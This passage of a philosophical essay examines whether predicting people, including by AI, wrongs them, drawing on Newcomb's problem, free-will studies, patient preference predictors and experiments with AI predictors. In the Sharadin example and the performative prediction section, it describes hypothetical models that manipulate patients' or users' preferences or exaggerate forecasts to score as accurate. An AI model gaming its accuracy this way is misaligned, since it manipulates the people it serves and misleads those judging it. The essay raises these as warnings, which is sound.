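She can also keep reasoning with him. Suppose he tells her that he has left his job in a bar and started taking medication. If she considers whether these changes will help and lowers her estimate to 50%, she has engaged with his reasons. But if she considers only that people who promise to quit usually offer reasons, she has dismissed him much as the father dismissed Marge. Either forecast could turn out to be more accurate, so we can't tell from a forecast's accuracy whether she has respected him.

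Enoch and Spectre ask what it would be like for Martin to receive Ruth's trust if she owed it to him whatever the evidence. If she told him that the evidence clearly points to a relapse, but that she believes he will stay sober because she values their friendship, this would hardly comfort him, because he wants her to find him trustworthy. They conclude that beliefs in themselves never wrong people. When we feel wronged by a belief, they think, the real fault is in something close to it, such as a prejudice or a failure to hear the person out.

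The arguments about friends and spouses don't transfer easily to a phone company. Martin expects Ruth to believe him because they are friends and he gave her his word, but he doesn't expect this of the company's software. An engineer who read the forecast would have a belief about him, but strangers don't owe each other the trust that friends do. Chatbots are a harder case, because people do tell them about their plans to stop drinking. But it is unclear whether a chatbot can believe someone in the sense Marušić and White have in mind.

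### Defying the odds

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has an objection that doesn't depend on friendship. She argues, as quoted by the broadcasting industry site NAB Amplify, that respecting people includes acknowledging that they can change themselves and their circumstances. If we decide what someone's future will be and treat them accordingly, she says, we deny them the chance to defy the odds. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, Véliz (2026) adds that forecasting a person's future like the weather treats them as an inert object. In a podcast conversation, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she accepts forecasts about whole populations, for example in public health, but opposes predictions about individuals, at least when jobs, grants or criminal justice are at stake.

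Most of her examples involve someone acting on the forecast. In an earlier essay, *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, she describes an applicant whom an algorithm rates as 75% likely to be a bad employee. Companies will avoid him if they have applicants with lower risk scores. If the ratings are calibrated, 25 of every 100 people with that score would have been good employees, and a company that rejects all 100 never finds out which ones.

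Those 25 have a strong complaint, but it isn't that the algorithm knew too much about them. A more accurate algorithm would have given many of them a lower risk score, and a perfect one would have given all of them a score of zero. The people who lose from greater accuracy are the other 75, some of whom might have been hired by a company that couldn't tell them apart. They have lost a chance to get the job, though not a chance that they would have turned into good work. (This assumes that the job itself wouldn't have changed them, which Véliz could fairly dispute.)

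If nobody acts on the forecast, the applicant keeps every chance he had. Véliz also argues that predictions are closer to commands than to descriptions, because people tend to obey them, as when a teacher tells a student that she will fail. But people can't obey a prediction they never hear. Her warning about self-fulfilling predictions also applies only when a prediction influences someone.

In a later interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), Véliz gives a further reason to worry about accurate predictions, even when they do no direct damage. She says that getting better at predicting people tends to be a bad sign, because it means we are creating the behavior we predict. Her extreme example is that you can predict where someone will be tomorrow by putting him in jail. This is a good reason to ask how a government or a platform became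 so accurate, but people can be predictable without being controlled. The regression on Facebook Likes predicted people's politics without causing them, and a woman who always keeps her promises is easy to predict because of the kind of person she has chosen to be.

Only one part of Véliz's argument, the claim about inert objects, still applies to mere prediction. It is unconvincing because forecasters don't have to ignore people's capacity to choose. Ruth's estimate depends on how hard she thinks Martin will try, a factor that has no equivalent in predicting what a cloud will do. A forecast of 80% also leaves a one-in-five chance that he stays sober. If he does, he will have defied the odds, which is possible only if there were odds to begin with. Ruth would be arrogant to treat 80% as certainty, but that would be a mistake about what her evidence shows, and a more careful forecaster can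 avoid it.

### Whether perfect prediction leaves people free

Véliz says in the same interview that knowing exactly where you will be in a year would be a tragedy, because it would mean that your destiny was sealed. But Immanuel Kant, whose ethics is the source of much modern talk about respect for persons, wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that we could still call a man free even if we could calculate his future conduct as surely as an eclipse of the sun or moon. He thought we could make that calculation if we had complete insight into the man's way of thinking and knew every motive and outside influence that acted on him.

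Kant's reason was that we can regard the same person in two ways. Seen as part of nature, his actions follow from earlier causes. Seen as the author of his actions, he could have followed the moral law whatever those causes were. Many philosophers find the second view hard to accept because it seems to place a person's freedom outside time. A more modest version of the point is that you can be almost certain a kind friend won't kick your dog without her being any less free. If you predict what she will do from her reasons, you are assuming that she acts on reasons.

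Researchers have tested whether ordinary people share Kant's view. In *It's OK if "My Brain Made Me Do It"* (2014), Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter asked students in Georgia to imagine a woman called Jill who wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict all her decisions, including her votes, with 100% accuracy before she is aware of having made them. Nahmias later reported in *Scientific American* that more than 80% of participants thought such technology was possible, 87% said Jill still had free will, and about three-quarters denied that the technology would show that people lack it.

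Participants were much less willing to say that Jill acted freely when the neuroscientists could also use the technology to manipulate her decisions. The researchers found a similar pattern in two more experiments, one that stressed that the mind is nothing more than the brain and one in which mind readers made the predictions without a scanner. Most participants seem to have regarded manipulation, not prediction, as the threat to freedom.

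Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) suspected that people were misreading the stories. In six experiments on scenarios of this kind, reported in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, they found that participants brought in their own belief that choices are undetermined, even though the scenarios described perfect prediction. Someone may therefore say that Jill is free because he assumes she could have proved the neuroscientists wrong. If so, the earlier results reflect people's reluctance to imagine perfect prediction more than their views on whether it is compatible with freedom.

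Neither paper examined whether the neuroscientists had treated Jill with respect, and a person can be free and still have a complaint about how others see her. The results do count against the simple argument that being predicted offends people because it shows that they aren't free. Most participants didn't draw that conclusion even from a scanner that was never wrong, and real predictions are far from perfect. Newcomb's problem bears on the more formal question of whether the existence of a perfect predictor is consistent with free choice.

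### The value of being known

Spouses often predict each other accurately without disrespect, which suggests that accurate prediction is not disrespectful in itself. A husband may know that his wife will turn down a job abroad before she has finished reading the offer, and she may know which of his friends he will call when his father dies. In the comparison of computers with human judges, the software needed more Likes to beat a spouse than to beat anyone else. People often value being known this well. William Swann and colleagues (1994), in *Authenticity and Positivity Strivings in Marriage and Courtship*, found that married people felt closest to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even if that view was unflattering, while people who were only dating felt closest to partners who thought well of them.

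Someone who agrees with Véliz could reply that a spouse knows you in a different way than a program does. A friend who predicts that you will return a lost wallet is giving you credit for honesty, but a program that predicts the same thing from your shopping is not. This reply has some merit, but spouses also predict each other from habit alone, and few people mind. The difference is also less clear with language models, because a model that has read a long interview can base its forecast on the reasons the person gave.

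### Predicting what patients would choose

Many people think that respecting a patient can require predicting her wishes accurately. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors try to choose the treatment she would have chosen. Most patients have left no written instructions, so doctors usually ask a relative. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time.

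A patient preference predictor is a program that would make this prediction in place of the relative, or help the relative make it. In its original form it would rely on what people of the same age, sex and background say they want. In 2007 the same three researchers tested a very crude version, a rule that assumed people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was about as accurate as the surrogates, so the surrogates' personal knowledge of the patients gave them little or no advantage on that test.

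Critics objected that such a program would disrespect patients by deciding for them on the basis of what other people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) respond by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material from the particular patient, such as her writings and past treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate than the original predictor's and would also reflect the patient's own values and reasons. The critics objected that the original predictor wasn't individual enough, whereas Véliz accepts predictions about populations and objects to those about individuals.

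The argument from accuracy is that if surrogates predict correctly for 68 patients in 100 and a program does so for 75, seven more patients in every 100 get the treatment they would have chosen. But the 75% is only an illustration, and Earp and his co-authors were proposing a system, not reporting how well one had worked. The weak results of most digital twins give some reason to doubt that a program would be that accurate, though twins did better when their data covered the subject of the question. A model given a patient's thoughts on her mother's last illness might therefore do much better than one given her personality scores.

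Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, raises a different problem in *Predicting and Preferring*. He points out that a wrong prediction can be made right by changing either the prediction or the world, and ordinary training for accuracy doesn't rule out the second. A weather model can't make it rain, but a prediction about what a patient wants may influence what she wants. Sharadin compares this with recommendation software, which shows people more of what it predicts they will like, and people tend to like things more as they see more of them.

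In one of Sharadin's examples, a doctor tells a patient that the hospital's model predicts she prefers radiation to surgery. She says that she prefers surgery, and the doctor offers to show her gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps because her answer lowers the model's score. No doctor should do this, and Sharadin argues that before anyone tries such models on patients, developers must show that the models have no incentive to do something similar. Sharadin knows of no method for showing this.

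The objection is strongest when the model talks to people who can still change their minds, or learns from their later answers. It is weaker for an unconscious patient, because a model trained once on her old letters can't alter what she wrote, and she will never see its prediction. But if the model was also an assistant she had talked to for years, it could have influenced her wishes long before she fell ill. The objection applies only when the prediction reaches someone it can influence, not to prediction alone.

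### Consent, mutuality and purpose

Consent can make a prediction acceptable, but many predictions are acceptable without it. It therefore can't fully explain why a good guess can be welcome from a spouse or a medical program and insulting from a company. A passage accompanying *The Fight for the Future*, a Speaking Out of Place podcast episode about Véliz's new book, includes the complaint that nobody has asked your permission to make guesses about you. A patient could authorize a predictor while she is well, which would remove most objections to it. But friends predict each other without asking permission, and a relative may guess what an unconscious patient would want even if the patient never authorized anyone.

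Mutuality explains more about friends. Ruth has a forecast about Martin, but he could make one about her, and either can ask what the other thinks and argue with it. A company's customers can do neither. But the doctor's knowledge of a patient isn't mutual, nor is a parent's knowledge of a baby. One-sided knowledge gives one party more power, which is a reason to put checks on companies, but it doesn't show that the party who knows more has the wrong attitude.

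The purpose of a prediction seems to matter most. The medical predictor is meant to give a patient what she would have asked for when she can't answer herself. If she wakes up, the doctor should ask her and follow her answer, even if the program has been right about 99 patients out of 100. Relying on the program when she can speak would be insulting even if it turned out to be right. Similarly, the husband does nothing wrong by knowing that his wife will refuse the job abroad, but it would be wrong for him to write to the employer and refuse on her behalf.

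In both cases the insult comes from substituting a forecast for the person's own answer. Greater accuracy doesn't lessen the insult, and it makes it more tempting not to ask. Predicting what someone will do doesn't by itself replace their answer. Martin might still wish that Ruth had more faith in him, and he could reasonably be disappointed in her as a friend, but he couldn't make the same complaint about a program that had reached the same figure and stored it in a file.

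## What Newcomb's problem shows about being predicted

The best-known thought experiment about accurate prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised around 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick used it to show that two plausible rules for rational choice can conflict. The problem is also a good test for complaints about being predicted, because the predictor is almost always right and the person choosing knows it.

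You face two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it expected you to take only the closed box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both boxes, or to decide by something like a coin flip, it left the closed box empty. You know all this, and the being can no longer change what is in the boxes.

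### One box or two

Nozick restated the arguments for each choice in a guest contribution to *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column. The expected-value argument favors taking only the closed box, or one-boxing. If you do, the being has almost certainly foreseen it, and you will almost certainly get $1 million. If you take both boxes, the being has almost certainly foreseen that too, and you will probably get $1,000.

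The dominance argument favors two-boxing. Either the million is already in the closed box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1 million, and if it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Nozick imagines that the back of the closed box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, you would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes.

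Two-boxers have to explain why they should ignore such strong evidence about the closed box. Nozick's explanation uses a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thinks it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball for that reason, since his choice can't change who his father is. Two-boxers think that leaving $1,000 behind is the same mistake. (Nozick warns that a clear case can't settle an unclear one just by resembling it.)

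Philosophers have developed theories that support each answer. Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by what you should expect if you learn that you have done it, so you take one box. Under causal decision theory, you judge an act by what it causes, so you take both. Logical decision theory, a more recent family of theories, also recommends one box, but for a different reason. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that people following this approach decide as though they were choosing the output of their own decision procedure, which the predictor has also worked out.

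Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with an answer, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest suggested ways to cheat or thought the situation was impossible.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly perfect for the two arguments to conflict. Let $s$ be the small prize in the open box, $L$ the large prize, and $p$ the probability that the being predicts you correctly, whichever choice you make. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is worth $pL$. Two-boxing is worth $s + (1-p)L$, because you always get the small prize and you get the large one if the being is wrong. One-boxing is therefore better if

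$$pL > s + (1-p)L, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2L}$$

With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the being is right more than 50.05% of the time, assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same to you. If the being is right 51% of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 on average and two-boxing is worth $491,000.

It matters that $p$ is the same for both choices. Suppose the being always predicts one-boxing. It would be right about 71% of the readers who picked one of the two options (89 of 126), far above the threshold. But it would put the million in every closed box, so everyone should take both. If the being predicts one-boxing for a share $a$ of one-boxers and a share $b$ of two-boxers, the general condition for one-boxing is

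$$a - b > \frac{s}{L}$$

The difference $a - b$ is the measure Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. A being that always makes the same prediction scores zero, however often it is right. The prediction therefore matters to an evidential reasoner only if the being has skill, but here a score just over 0.001 is enough.

This makes the problem a poor guide to when a predictor becomes too accurate. The threshold depends on the prizes, and would be 95% if the open box held $900,000 but 50.00005% if it held $1. Causal decision theorists don't recognize any threshold, since they would take both boxes even if the being were right 99.9% of the time. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also call the being's perfect accuracy a "red herring", but their reason is that the two sides are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the being controls how closely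 its predictions match people's choices, and two-boxers assume that they can make their choice statistically independent of the prediction. The two assumptions can't both hold, whether the being is right every time or 60% of the time.

The most promising candidate for a natural line concerns how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could stage Newcomb's problem today with a moderately accurate predictor that relied on ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks people should take both boxes in that case. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. You couldn't then tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulation, whose decision causes the being to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. (Whether such a simulation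 would matter morally is a separate question.)

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters, so a being that reliably predicts you would need to know everything that could affect your decision. He thinks such a being would in effect have a copy of you.

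But most people don't decide this way. If a philosopher has spent 20 years defending two-boxing in print, anyone who has read her work can predict her choice. Predicting her very accurately therefore doesn't require a copy of her. A predictor might need copies to be right about everybody, including people who decide on a whim, but no existing system comes close to that accuracy.

### Whether a prediction takes away the choice

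Some of the magazine's readers objected that nobody can choose freely if a being already knows what they will do. They argued that the being made its prediction yesterday, you can't change the past, and the being is never wrong, so you will do what it predicted and can't do anything else.

The last step doesn't follow. If a friend who never misjudges what she sees is watching you sit, it follows that you are sitting, but not that you are unable to stand up. The being's prediction comes before your choice, but it doesn't cause that choice any more than your friend's watching causes you to sit. If you had been going to choose differently, the being would presumably have found different evidence and made a different prediction.

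Nozick adds that predictability and determinism are different. A decision could be predictable without being determined by prior causes, for example if the being could see ahead in time. Laws of nature could also determine every event but be impossible to compute, so nobody could use them to make predictions.

The objection does hold under a demanding definition of freedom. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) distinguishes two ideas of free choice. The stronger one, which he considers standard in economics, requires people's decisions to be independent of each other, so your choice would have no connection with what anyone predicts. The weaker one requires only that you could have acted otherwise, which can be true of a predictable person. But the stronger idea doesn't support a special complaint about very accurate predictors, because even a barista who guesses a regular's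 order slightly better than chance would show that the customer wasn't free.

If whatever makes you predictable, such as the state of your brain before you choose, also makes you unfree, it does so whether or not anyone predicts your choice. Stopping AI systems from predicting people would at most keep those people from learning that they were never free.

Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation to show his support for free will. The being would almost certainly predict this, but he was willing to lose the million to make the gesture. Nozick remarks that no reader defended the opposite gesture of taking only the closed box, which would either win the million or prove that the being makes mistakes.

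### Rewards for being a certain kind of person

Someone could accept all this and still object to the pressure the being puts on people by paying them for their dispositions before they act. Several readers said that if the being made its prediction after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try hard to settle on one box. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick replies that the being could foresee that change of mind too. The only dependable way to get the million is therefore to be someone who will leave the $1,000.

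If you heard about the boxes a year in advance, even causal decision theory would favor turning yourself into a one-boxer, because the change could still affect the prediction. On average, one-boxers get more than two-boxers by

$$(2p-1)L - s$$

which is $19,000 when the being is 51% accurate and $799,000 when it is 90% accurate. Accuracy therefore increases the pressure.

Something similar could happen at work. Suppose an employer promotes the people its software predicts will stay for five years. An employee can't earn the promotion by staying, because the employer decides first. If the software is crude and relies on signs such as owning a house nearby, she can imitate the signs. If it is very accurate, imitation won't help, and she has to become someone who will stay. Most employers reward conduct and leave employees' plans alone, so this would be a new and rather intrusive kind of pressure.

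But the pressure comes from the being acting on its predictions when it fills the boxes. If it wrote its predictions in a notebook and gave everyone the same two boxes, nobody would have a reason to become a one-boxer. Likewise, the employee has nothing to gain from changing her plans if the employer promotes people on their record and ignores the software. Newcomb's problem is therefore a good argument against some uses of accurate predictions, but not against making them.

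One objection is that people can't know which predictors will start acting on their predictions, as Newcomb's predictor does when it fills the boxes, so they will change themselves just in case. The belief that predictors exist would then put pressure on people even if no prediction were ever used. A 2026 experiment with an AI as the predictor bears on whether people respond this way.

### When it pays to be predictable

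One-boxers get the million only because the being can tell what they will do. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives a more realistic case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver around will take him home in return for a large reward. He has no money on him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. By then he will be safe, and if he cares only about himself, he will have no reason to keep the promise. He is also a bad liar, so if he knows he won't pay, the driver will see it in his face and leave him behind.

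An honest man in the same position gets home because the driver correctly expects him to pay. Suppose the driver is right about 90% of people, whether or not they are honest. She rescues 90% of the honest travelers and 10% of the cheats. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would have to treat them all alike, and she might leave everyone in the desert if cheats were common. An honest traveler would therefore have good reason to object to a rule that forbade the driver to predict what individuals will do.

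Fourny makes a related point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his version, if the players correctly foresee each other and reason alike, they will either both cooperate and get 2 each or both betray and get 1 each, so they should cooperate. Fourny adds that someone who thinks others can foresee everything she does is less likely to betray them, even if she is mistaken. Neal, however, thinks a player who cares only about his own payoff should still betray, because his choice doesn't cause the other player's.

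Being predictable can hurt you. A blackmailer who can predict your response has a reason to threaten you if you would pay and to pick someone else if you wouldn't. As in matching pennies, the effect of being predictable depends partly on whether the predictor's interests conflict with yours.

The rescue is a reason for AI systems to keep the ability to predict people, and to use it when the person would want them to. But the driver's prediction, like Angelina Jolie's risk estimate, helps only if someone acts on it, so the rescue doesn't support making predictions that no one will act on.

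### What happens when people hear the forecast

In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what the being predicted. If it announced that you would take both boxes, you could take one just to prove it wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls people "contrapredictive" when they care more about surprising the predictor than about which option they get. People can often infer a forecast without being told it. When an insurer rejects a driver because of his record, he realizes that the insurer expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully and prove it wrong.

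Scriven argues that such people can be unpredictable even if the forecaster says nothing. Suppose a contrarian has all the forecaster's information and can work out what it implies. If it implies that he will choose tea, he will choose coffee, and vice versa. So the information can't imply a correct prediction. If he flipped a coin between the two drinks, the forecaster would still be right half the time, but this method would always prevent a correct prediction. The forecaster can't get around it by reversing her prediction, because he would work out the reversal too.

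David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument assumes the forecaster and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work through the contrarian's reasoning to predict him, and he has to work through hers, including her calculation of his, to defy her. Either could in principle do enough calculation to beat a fixed amount by the other, but it doesn't follow that both can do enough against each other. She predicts him correctly if she finishes and he runs out of time, but she can only guess if she can't finish.

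Lewis and Richardson accept that a contrarian who hears the forecast will defy it, so the limit is on telling people such predictions, not on making them. Aaronson thinks a forecaster needs only slightly more computing power than the person she is predicting, and a company will usually have much more than its customers. The forecaster can also prove afterwards that she knew what the person would do, by sealing her forecast in an envelope for him to open once he has acted. Aaronson suspects that a long run of correct forecasts revealed this way would change how the person saw himself as much as hearing them in advance would. However, this isn't a case of only making predictions, because the person is eventually told what they were.

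### Published forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and so change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper the same year, showed that this isn't always so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let $x$ be the published forecast, as a share between 0 and 1, and let $R(x)$ be the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

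$$R(x) = x$$

The difference $R(x) - x$ can't be negative when $x$ is 0 or positive when $x$ is 1. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some $x$ from 0 to 1. A forecast of that value, called a fixed point, is correct after everyone has reacted to it.

Suppose an app forecasts what share of commuters will take a bridge. If it forecasts that nobody will, 80% do, and each extra 10 points in the forecast puts off another 5% of all commuters. If the app forecasts a share $x$, the share who take the bridge is therefore $R(x) = 0.8 - 0.5x$. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because only 40% would then take the bridge, but if the app forecasts 53.3%, 53.3% will take it. In more complicated settings there may be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies a correct public prediction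 may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

The theorem is harder to apply to one person, who either takes the bridge or doesn't. A forecaster can announce a probability instead, but a contrarian's behavior may change abruptly when that probability crosses a threshold. For example, a man might exercise whenever an app puts the chance that he will below 50%, and otherwise stay at home. Any single probability the app announces will be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can handle such abrupt changes by choosing their forecasts partly at random. If the app announces 49% or 51% with equal probability, the man exercises on about half the days, roughly as forecast.

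Perdomo also shows that forecasts of this kind can be calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes, like a daily forecast of a 50% chance of rain in a place where it rains on half the days. But anyone who knows the man's habit and sees today's forecast can predict him perfectly, as long as they don't tell him their prediction.

A system that aims for accuracy may not choose the fixed point as its forecast. Suppose a different man finds encouraging forecasts motivating, and exercises with probability $0.3 + 0.5x$ when the app announces a chance of $x$. The honest forecast is 60%, because hearing it makes his actual chance 60%. If the developer scores the app by average squared error, where lower is better, this forecast scores 0.24. Announcing 100% raises his actual chance to 80% and scores 0.20. The app therefore scores better by exaggerating, because a man who exercises on 80%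 of days is easier to predict than one who exercises on 60%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast that earns the best score is almost never a fixed point, even with scoring rules that make honesty optimal when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of becoming more accurate: learning what people do, and steering them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Sharadin's worry about medical predictors that change patients' preferences concerns steering. More exercise may be good for the man, but the same incentive would apply if the app forecast his drinking. Developers therefore have good reason not to reward a system for the accuracy of forecasts it gives people about themselves.

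### Choices that nobody could predict

Aaronson argues that some human choices may be unpredictable even with the best technology that physics allows, in the sense that there is no reliable way to assign them even a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Radioactive decay is random but doesn't have this kind of uncertainty, because physicists can calculate its probabilities exactly, and Aaronson thinks nobody would call a decaying atom free. If people's choices involve Knightian uncertainty, a forecaster couldn't expect figures such as a 70% chance that someone will leave her job to be calibrated.

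Quantum mechanics might limit how accurately a machine can predict a person. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a scanner might be unable to record every relevant detail of a living brain without destroying it. Tiny differences that it missed could grow, as they do in chaotic systems, until they affected what the person did. Aaronson doesn't claim that brains work this way, and he is skeptical of the larger theory he builds on the idea. He thinks science hasn't yet settled how well a machine could predict people without harming them.

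Aaronson cares about the answer partly because he tends to think free will requires this kind of unpredictability. He accepts that people could be free in a universe governed by mechanical laws. But if someone built a machine that gave the right probabilities for all of Alice's future choices, and she could check its record, he finds it hard to see why anyone would still say she had free will. Kant would have disagreed, as would most of the students who read about Jill and her brain scanner. The earlier reply applies here too, since the machine would only reveal that Alice was already predictable.

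His other reason is that if a perfect predictor amounts to a copy of the person, people could face strange decisions. For example, a traveler might send a complete scan of herself to Mars, where a machine would build a new body from it, and someone would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth. If minds can't be copied, nobody will have to make such decisions.

Even if Aaronson is right, people would have little protection from ordinary prediction. Someone whose choices were truly unpredictable one time in ten could still lose a lot to a company that predicted the other nine correctly. Aaronson says that people are obviously somewhat predictable, since otherwise advertisers and demagogues would have nothing to exploit. He wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time even when users were trying to be random.

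Aaronson therefore thinks that it matters how accurate a prediction is and how far ahead it is made. He expects that people would feel threatened by a machine that predicted their decisions with 99% accuracy, but wouldn't even find 51% uncanny. Predicting a choice a minute ahead seems to him quite different from predicting it a tenth of a second ahead, when it may be little more than a reflex. He would also ask whether the machine does better than his grandmother or an experienced cold reader (a performer who guesses facts about strangers from their appearance and reactions). Few studies of digital twins have included this kind of comparison, which is more demanding than comparing against a group average.

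## What people do when they believe they are predicted

Aaronson thought that people's reactions to a predictor would depend on how accurate it was. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, many people gave up money because researchers had falsely told them that an AI was predicting their behavior.

### Newcomb's problem for a few dollars

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 participants. Three of the studies used Newcomb's problem, with an AI as the predictor and real money at stake. Box A was open and held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants had to pass a comprehension check before choosing, and they weren't told how accurate the AI was. In the first study, the program made the same prediction for everyone, that they would take only Box B.

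That study replaced the AI with a random picker wheel for half of its 200 participants. With no prediction, these people had no reason to leave the dollar in Box A. Of the 100 people with the AI, 41 took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 with the wheel. In the second study, with 601 participants, 15.3% took one box when a random generator decided, and 45% did when they merely read that an AI had predicted their choice.

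Another group in the second study first chatted with GPT-4.1, answering questions about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. The chat ended with a description of their personality and a statement that the model now knew what they would do. In this group, 42% took one box. The conversation made no detectable difference, so the label "AI" seems to have been enough to influence people's choices.

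Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). About 43% of people took one box with the AI, compared with about 18% without it. Some of the 18% presumably misunderstood the task or felt like gambling, and the AI groups must have included some people like that too.

Naito and Shirado also report that one-boxing cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Both figures compare the AI groups with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. If Box B is always full, everyone can have $4, and the 42.9% who take one box each give up a quarter of that, so the average loss is 10.7%. If Box B is always empty, those who take only that box earn nothing, and the average loss is 42.9%. The random groups are a fairer baseline for measuring what the AI cost people, since some people in those groups also left the dollar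 behind. Against that baseline, the loss is between 6.5% and 30%.

The third study, with 303 participants, replaced the boxes with three stories. In one, you have finished interviewing with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will stop interviewing elsewhere. It has already made its prediction and decision, and you will hear in two weeks. An equally attractive company now invites you to an interview. Declining can't affect the first company's decision, so you would be giving up a chance of a job for nothing. The other two stories involved a coupon for free mobile data and a low-paid freelance task.

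Across the stories, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had made one. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect, perhaps because some participants distrusted AI or objected to its role in hiring. One participant declined the interview to avoid jeopardizing the first offer, which suggests they hadn't fully accepted that the decision was final. That doubt would be sensible in real life, because companies do change their decisions.

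### Why people left the dollar behind

With prizes of $1 and $3, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is more than about 66.7% accurate, up from 50.05%. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly. Their average estimate was about 62%. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both, so taking both is better even by the reasoning one-boxers use.

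Although averages can hide people who put the AI's accuracy at 80% and had a good reason to take one box, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore doesn't explain why some people left the dollar and others didn't. Naito and Shirado suggest that people differed in how they connected their own choice to the prediction. One-boxers treated their choice as a sign of what the AI had foreseen, while two-boxers treated the prediction as a separate fact. They fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of reasoning, and it gave more weight to the one-boxers' kind when the predictor was an AI. They put the probability that this difference is real at only 83%, which they concede is not decisive.

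Participants who took only Box B gave different reasons for their choice. Some reasoned that the AI would foresee it, while others said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. One of the latter, who was fairly risk-averse, assumed that the chatbot had noticed this, so they took the riskier option. But if the AI had expected this person to play safe and take both boxes, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing.

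These comments are the closest the experiments come to showing people avoiding a choice because they think someone has predicted it. The participants who wrote them resemble Scriven's contrarians, unless they misread the rules. A few written comments can't establish how common such defiance is, but they show that one-boxing isn't always submission to the AI. The 43% therefore overstates the share of people who went along with what they thought it had predicted.

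People with more knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to take one box, so teaching people more about AI in general may do little to weaken the effect. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take one box. Beliefs about free will and determinism made no difference.

### How a guess becomes accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. For about half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted two. These fixed guesses were right 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In Merton's example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is failing and rush to withdraw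 their money.

The comparison doesn't fit very well. The rise came from the group in which the AI always predicted two boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took Box B alone earned nothing that round, and by the last round only 30.6% still took it alone. People will learn to stop choosing an empty box whatever the reason it is empty. The study had no group in which a random device emptied the box five times in a row, so there is no way to tell how much the prediction added. It is odd that so many people persisted. After seeing Box B come up empty four times, they still took it alone at twice the rate of people with a random generator in the second study.

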